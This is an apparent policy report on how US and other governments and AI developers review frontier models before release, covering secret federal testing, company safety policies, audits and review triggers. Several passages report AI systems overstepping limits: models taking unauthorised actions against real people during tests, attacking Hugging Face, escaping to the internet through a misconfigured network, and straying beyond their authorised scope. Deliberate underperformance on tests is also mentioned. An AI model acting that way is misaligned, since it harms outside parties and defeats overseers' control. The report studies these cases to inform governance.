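The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. When Axios asked about the difference, the White House official replied that the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Secrecy is easy to defend for the test questions but much harder to defend for the reviewers' identities or the application process, since revealing those would not help anyone cheat or attack.

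Criticism grew in the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On October 13, Conner still listed what the framework covers as an open question.

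The White House had apparently neither published nor changed the framework by early December, and its later announcements concern other matters. On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed a September accord on their own internal controls and auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they set and mentions no change to government testing. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of October 4, or by around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

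### GPT-5.6: a launch at the government's request

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public before the framework existed. In early May, one of its executives said that officials had been given early access to the previous model, GPT-5.5, for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). The company began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June.

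On June 24, Altman told his staff that only a small group of partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request, as The Information first reported. The request came from the White House's cyber and science policy offices, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable.

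Altman also spoke on the same Wednesday to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model, according to another unnamed source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information, reports that OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials, but Lutnick warned it not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI had to get approval without a published list of who had to give it.

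#### Approved or merely shared?

The limited preview began on Friday, June 26, with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved their participation, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. Altman's memo to staff, quoted by The Information, also described approval "on a customer by customer basis". Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock was one way to access the model. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not name the participants or say what kinds of organisations they were.

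OpenAI used softer wording in its public post, writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". That could mean that OpenAI only notified officials, whereas the memo and the press accounts suggest that officials had a veto and could strike names from the list. The accounts are compatible, since a company can share a list and then wait for approval, but nobody has published the exchange with the government that would settle the point.

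OpenAI complied but objected. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay because it thought this was the best way to get a wider release within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for later models. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

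The government and OpenAI also seem to have judged the danger differently. OpenAI considered the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, better at finding and fixing security holes than at carrying out full attacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the models "High" for cybersecurity, one step below the top level, because in testing they could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own. Officials did not publicly explain why this was insufficient.

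#### The release and the denial

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday, July 7, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that the models would come out on Thursday, July 9, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public that day.

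A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". By this account, OpenAI itself decided to limit the launch and then to end the limit.

According to Axios, the June request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. Officials had stopped Anthropic in the spring from giving Mythos to more organisations, but partners were already using that model.

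OpenAI's experience was much milder than Anthropic's. It had warning, kept some customers and lost less than two weeks. The sequence also resembled the executive order's, with about a month of government previews, then access for selected partners, then for everyone else. But the order lets the government help choose partners as a group and does not mention further official testing before the public launch.

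Outsiders can't judge what the extra 13 days achieved. Axios's source did not say what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The system card says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but that comparison can't show whether the safeguards improved during the preview.

### Four later models

The order does not require anyone to announce a government test, so the public finds out only if the developer or the testers choose to say so. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the table sets out what the developer's promises and earlier dealings with officials suggest. These are reasons to expect testing, but they do not establish whether any of the four was tested.

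| Model | Reason to expect government testing | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI submitted its two previous models and accepted the August framework. Astra is its first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale | Whether the NSA designated it, who tested it, and whether officials approved partners as they had for GPT-5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | In June Anthropic promised testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security | Whether an update to Fable 5 counts as a significant advance |
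| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | The same promise, and acceptance of the August framework | Whether it counts as an advance on Anthropic's Mythos-class models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Google commented on the draft framework and accepted the final version | Whether it met the definition, and how long officials had it |

Astra should be the easiest case. Its developer places it at the top of the company's own risk scale, so it would be hard to explain a classified threshold for cyber capabilities that did not cover it. Fable 5.1 is harder because it is an updated model. Anthropic's promise depends on how much a model advances, and the company is the first to judge that.

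A disclosure would also need some detail to be useful. "The government tested this model" could mean a month of testing the finished product with its safeguards switched off, or two days of testing an early version. For a hospital deciding whether to trust Larch, the version tested, the length of the test and any unresolved finding matter more than the fact that officials tested it.

### The institutes' testing agreements

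Agreements between developers and government testers predate the order. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on assessing and reducing risks. Later that year it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

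The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It relies on private partners for some of its tests. Under an arrangement announced in February 2025, Scale AI has developed a set of 600 questions on chemistry that can be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The centre's interests are therefore broader than the executive order's benchmarks, which cover only cyber capabilities.

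The UK AI Security Institute relies on similar promises. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test new models before and after release. The institute has had more access than an ordinary customer would. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during those tests. The institute disclosed these actions even though they embarrassed the developers and arguably the institute itself, which had given the models internet access.

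Mythos 5 had been with partners for weeks by then, so testing under these arrangements doesn't stop at release. But a developer can give testers less time or an earlier version of the model, and the testers' only real sanction is to say so publicly, at the risk of losing access to the next model.

It is unclear how the American agreements fit with the August framework. The agreements are between one centre and each company, while the framework reportedly spreads the review over several offices, and the order lets the NSA decide which models are covered. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work so that people can see and question it. CAISI would be the natural choice, since it is civilian and has the experience, but the order gives it no formal say over which models are covered.

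### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

The White House has a straightforward legal case for calling the testing voluntary, since no statute requires developers to submit models and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Fortune, OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment. If Axios's source is right, OpenAI started working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the export-control order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain its cooperation.

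Critics question how much developers can actually refuse. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested on June 16 that the ban on foreigners using Fable might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Ten days later, GPT-5.6 came out under restrictions. Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic was therefore not a special case. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing and sees the export-control order as an implicit threat to every later model.

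People who disagree on most other things describe the system in similar terms. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

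The critics want different remedies. Thierer objects that officials are deciding too much. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable federal rules, and its main objection is that only the companies have seen the current ones. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Publishing the framework would partly satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation but do little to address Thierer's objection.

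The choice of partners is most open to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the latest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds them from the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But as long as officials approve names on an unpublished list, a company or party left off it would have no decision to appeal and might not know it had been excluded. Smaller developers also worry about being left out, and told Nolan that customers could come to prefer products they regard as "government-approved". The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

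There is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 needed a licence in practice. Altman wanted an open launch and did not get one, and the wide release followed official clearance, though the White House prefers another term for it. If officials had said nothing, OpenAI would probably have waited, as it would under an approval requirement. The main weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from unnamed sources and a memo known from press reports.

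It is less certain that every frontier model now needs permission. The best evidence against this would be a developer that declined a government request and released its model without consequences. The closest known case suggests that refusing does have consequences. According to David Sacks, Anthropic refused in June to fix or withdraw Fable, and the export-control order followed. Anthropic disputes his account, and a single refusal after release is limited evidence of what would happen if a developer refused before release.

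Developers also get less protection than a licence would give them. A licensed company can rely on a decision until the authority withdraws it for stated reasons. Officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 and approved its release before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI got a go-ahead for GPT-5.6, but the White House denies giving one, so the company would have nothing to show a court if officials changed their minds.

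## Company commitments and independent audits

No US agency has the formal power to refuse a release, so the developer makes the decision, under a safety policy it wrote itself. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models voluntarily, but Anthropic also dropped its strictest promise. Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Independent evaluators are gaining more access to the companies, but none can stop a release.

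### How a developer decides

The leading developers' policies have a common structure. The company lists dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. Its staff test a new model and, if it reaches a threshold, check whether the required safeguards are in place. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes to such harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

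If OpenAI had built Larch, the hypothetical model that can break into hospital networks, the advisory group would have to judge whether the new filter was good enough. OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which has that rating, to a small group of vetted customers. The model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Limiting access to vetted customers is a real safeguard, but OpenAI alone decided that it was enough.

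Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepare a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before a public launch. This version extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

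Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds:

- a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- an AI system has enough access and ability to sabotage an important organisation, such as an AI company;
- AI can automate research, above all research on AI itself.

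The list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although a dispute about hacking took Fable 5 off the market in June. Larch's main danger would not trigger any of the four. (Anthropic does restrict hacking, through the classifiers and partner programmes described earlier.)

Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval of the report only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

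A new model does not always get its own Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already covered. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, on a series of claims. The first is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

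All this resembles an approval process, with an applicant, reviewers and a decision, except that everyone involved works for the applicant.

### What the companies did

#### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

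Under the current version, Anthropic must delay a model in two situations, both of which involve models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic has to judge both situations itself, often with little knowledge of its rivals' unreleased models. The first situation is unlikely while several developers are within months of each other.

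Anthropic says it changed its policy because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, and concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had let people believe it would pause unilaterally. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong says the old policy was plainly unconditional and calls the change "massive". The old text mostly supports the critic, although a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

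On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic gave up the promise at about the time when it might have become hard to keep, though this doesn't prove that the approaching threshold caused the change.

Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, so outsiders can see what has changed. It also reports some of its own lapses. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. The board can approve a new version in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic may publish it as late as the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026.

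#### OpenAI pauses Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August are better evidence that a threshold can hold a developer back. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It then required its strictest security for all work with the model. Eleven days later, many training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to meet the new standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

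These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. The company took these measures only after its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the pause was partly a response to an accident. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

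On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. AFP reported that Astra's release began two days later. Nobody outside the company could easily tell which jobs had stopped in August or whether the new controls worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI for the reasons to pause and to resume.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An agent with this problem might, for example, be asked to repair one server and then go into another.

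This is probably the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a nearly finished product on safety grounds. It suggests that internal tests can change a launch date without an official order. But OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training had used a misconfigured network to get limited internet access on September 20, and OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Another escape, by a model that customers were using, might have cost OpenAI far more than a late upgrade, and the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

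Outsiders could confirm that the new model did not come out in October, but they could not check how badly it had failed the tests or what result would have been good enough.

#### A delay that investors did not punish

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next generation of models, to improve the protection of model weights and raise its standards for alignment. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. The company postponed the start of pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) incorrectly describes this as a postponed release.

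Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, and its shares were up about 8% after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors won't always punish caution. It is unclear whether the safety policy contributed to the rise. The company had activated part of the policy by mid-November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

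Both companies now use their own pauses to argue for regulation, as Grande (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360. They have an interest in rules that would make competitors bear the same costs. This gives them a reason to publicise the pauses, though the pauses may still be sincere.

#### Which promises a court can enforce

California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. This could make voluntary promises legally binding, so it matters which document the company files. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document, which has no binding provisions on internal use of models, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin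 reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The promises a state can enforce may therefore be weaker than the ones a company is known for.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

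1. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls.
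4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The auditor examines the company's controls. If Larch's developer had signed, the auditor would check whether the company's monitoring could detect Larch breaking into a hospital network. It would not have to say whether Larch was fit for release. The board committee would have to make sure the company repaired a faulty filter, but it could let the launch go ahead before the repair was finished.

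Trump called the Accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. According to Business Standard, it also doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

On December 3, officials and the six companies set the first deadlines, according to a White House statement cited by CNA. Each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by that same date, a softer promise than the others.

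The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor might start work without an agreed standard to apply. After December 31, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the January standards are strict unless the companies publish them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since published details of its arrangement, but less is publicly known about the terms OpenAI will offer.

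Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

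Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

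Embedding evaluators could solve much of the verification problem in the cases above. An evaluator with access to internal systems could confirm that training had stopped, or that executives had seen a bad test result before a launch. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work.

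Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic itself has invited. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

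In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have relented for METR, which has already disagreed with the company in public. According to Zvi, METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. It is still uncertain what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was too high.

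Anthropic's written policy guarantees less than this arrangement provides, so the company could end METR's wider access without breaking the policy. The policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, though the trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may not have a financial interest in the company.

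### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers choose the reviewers in all these arrangements, although Anthropic needs the trust's approval for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Payment varies. METR has said in the past that it takes no fees from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping clients use Claude. A critical report on Claude could be awkward for Accenture even if Anthropic did not pay for it.

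Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities and could switch to an agency likely to give higher ratings. AI developers have fewer auditors to choose from, which makes shopping around harder but also makes each auditor more dependent on its few clients.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | What the auditor may see | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
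|---|---|---|---|
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | No, the company's executives decide |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | No, but METR can publish the finding |
| White House Accord | Each company | Not specified | No, but the board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem |

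#### Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 is stronger than the Accord in one respect, because it legally requires independent audits. But the audits, which are annual and start in 2028, are not tied to any particular release. Larch could launch in March and change several times before an auditor looked at the developer's practices the following winter. A bad audit might help the state prove a violation, but the law does not require a developer to get a clean audit before releasing a model.

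California has started with rules for auditors, but SB 53 does not require an audit. Crowell & Moring describes the state's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that could certify developers.

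Illinois will require developers to be audited, and California will help establish who is competent to do the audits. Neither state gives auditors the power to hold back a model's release.

A bad finding may still give prosecutors evidence, and directors who ignored a written warning could find that hard to explain in court. For a listed company such as Anthropic, a critical report might also affect the share price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and proposes a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

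### The antitrust problem

Developers that agree to slow down together may break US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A joint decision to postpone new models could look like such an agreement even if the motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

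Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring, which thinks the Accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) trace the new phase of the debate to Amodei's September essay, which called on the industry to slow down deliberately.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to share a test for dangerous capabilities or exchange security fixes is easier to defend than an agreement on a common release date. A company that holds back a model on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has made no agreement, so antitrust law leaves it free to do so, though it risks losing customers to rivals. Each developer would lose less if they all paused together, but agreeing to do so is legally risky. Congress could remove that risk by exempting certain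 safety agreements or by imposing the delay itself.

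## Which models and which updates trigger a review

A law that makes releases wait for a review has to define which models it covers. It also needs a way to decide whether an updated model is still the one officials examined, a question that arises every few weeks. Legislators have mostly defined covered models by a numerical threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training, and let developers judge their own updates. Updates are the harder problem because developers release far more of them than new models, and some of the riskiest changes don't alter a model's weights.

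### Four triggers for a first review

Current laws and orders use four kinds of trigger, sometimes in combination.

| Trigger | Legal example | Figure | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Before training starts |
| Measured capability | US Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmarks | After testing, if officials share the result |
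| Developer size | The heavier duties in SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | At the start of each year |
| Official designation | EU AI Act; Executive Order 14409 | No fixed cut-off, though 10,000 business users count towards designation in the EU | When officials tell it |

#### Training compute

A developer can estimate roughly, before training a model, whether it will cross a compute threshold. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30%,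 so the true total could be 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

The guidelines' count also excludes failed experiments and the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the count excludes the computation that went into the large model. A company could therefore copy much of a rival model's ability with a small fraction of the computation. It would gain less by distilling its own model, because the guidelines may treat the result as a later stage of the same model.

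De Mooy adds that developers can plan their training to stay under a threshold, that more efficient algorithms weaken it, and that training late in the process can add abilities while using too little computation to cross it. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. In two years, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁶. It would no longer exceed California's threshold, though it would be just as dangerous.

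A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face its duties, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. This is a nuisance when companies only have to write a report, but it would be much worse under an approval process, because reviewers would spend their time on ordinary models while dangerous ones waited.

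#### Measured capability

A trigger based on what a model can do comes closer to the danger. Under the EU's legal test, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10²⁵ operations to train it only creates a presumption that they do. The European Commission expects that level of capability to rise over time, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen might stop counting as one of the most advanced when better models appear, without becoming any safer.

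The guidelines are stricter about safeguards and do not let a developer get a powerful model out of the systemic-risk class by arguing that its safeguards make it harmless. An approval law needs the same rule, or Larch's developer could avoid a review by pointing to its filter, which reviewers most need to examine.

The drawback is that somebody has to build and test the model first, which leaves little time before launch. The results can also be unclear for reasons other than ordinary measurement error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well the model runs influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern. But the company called the result inconclusive, because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. A law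 that required review above a certain score would need a rule for such results and a way to guard against developers who test half-heartedly and models that deliberately underperform.

#### Developer size

California counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary. It might still avoid it by funding a laboratory that it does not control. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales falls below the threshold, however capable its model is.

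Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't reliably show which models are dangerous. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation.

#### Official designation

Officials can also designate a specific model for review, which lets them catch a small but unusually dangerous one that falls below the numerical thresholds. Under the US order, the NSA's director makes this decision. Developers can decline to take part in the testing framework, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result.

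In the EU, a developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation there brings continuing duties but does not delay a launch, so the wait matters less than it would under an approval law, where a developer would need a much faster answer.

Designation works only if officials know that a model exists, and it lets them harass a company they dislike or spare one they favour. Published criteria would limit that abuse. De Mooy notes that US export rules have long set public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She would also use a public numerical threshold as a first screen for AI, backed by capability tests and an authority that can update the criteria.

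It seems best to give compute thresholds, capability tests, officials' discretion and company size different roles. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold would have to notify the authority, and capability tests would decide whether the model needs a full review. Officials could add a model that the threshold and tests had both missed, giving written reasons. Company size would affect only fees and paperwork. A small company with a distilled model could still escape review, because it would have no duty to notify the authority and officials might not hear of the model in time.

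### How current rules treat updates

In the EU, a developer's own update never creates a new model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does after the main training run as part of one model's life, before and after release, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, reads them the same way. This looks like a loophole, but the duty to assess risks also lasts for the model's whole life. What counts is whether the developer's earlier reasons for calling the risks acceptable still hold. The Code of Practice gives examples of grounds for doubt:

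- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better tests suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

An incident or a better test can therefore trigger a new assessment even if the developer has changed nothing. Approval laws need the same provision because problems can emerge after release, as when researchers found a bypass in Fable 5.

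The Code has a shortcut for versions that look harmless. A developer can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if it considers a version "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The version's benchmark scores must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small gains that don't matter for the risk in question. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment itself, so a developer cannot keep comparing each version with the one just before it. (Models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without one.)

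An outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls outside the rule. Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes far less computation, so a modification that makes a model much more dangerous would almost never reach the threshold.

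California's statute requires a new transparency report for "substantially modified" versions of a model but does not define the term. Each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides which changes count, so two companies could lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same change. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so they have no definition.

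A large developer can also change its definition of "substantially modified". It has 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so it could in principle relax the definition, release an update the next day and justify the change weeks later. By January 2027 and every year after, California's technology department must recommend any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature did not ask it to review "substantially modified".

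The phrase would matter much more in an approval law. The American AI Security Act would require another NSA review for each substantially modified version. A reading that covered every update would make reviews almost constant, while a very narrow one might let a single approval last for years.

#### What companies promise

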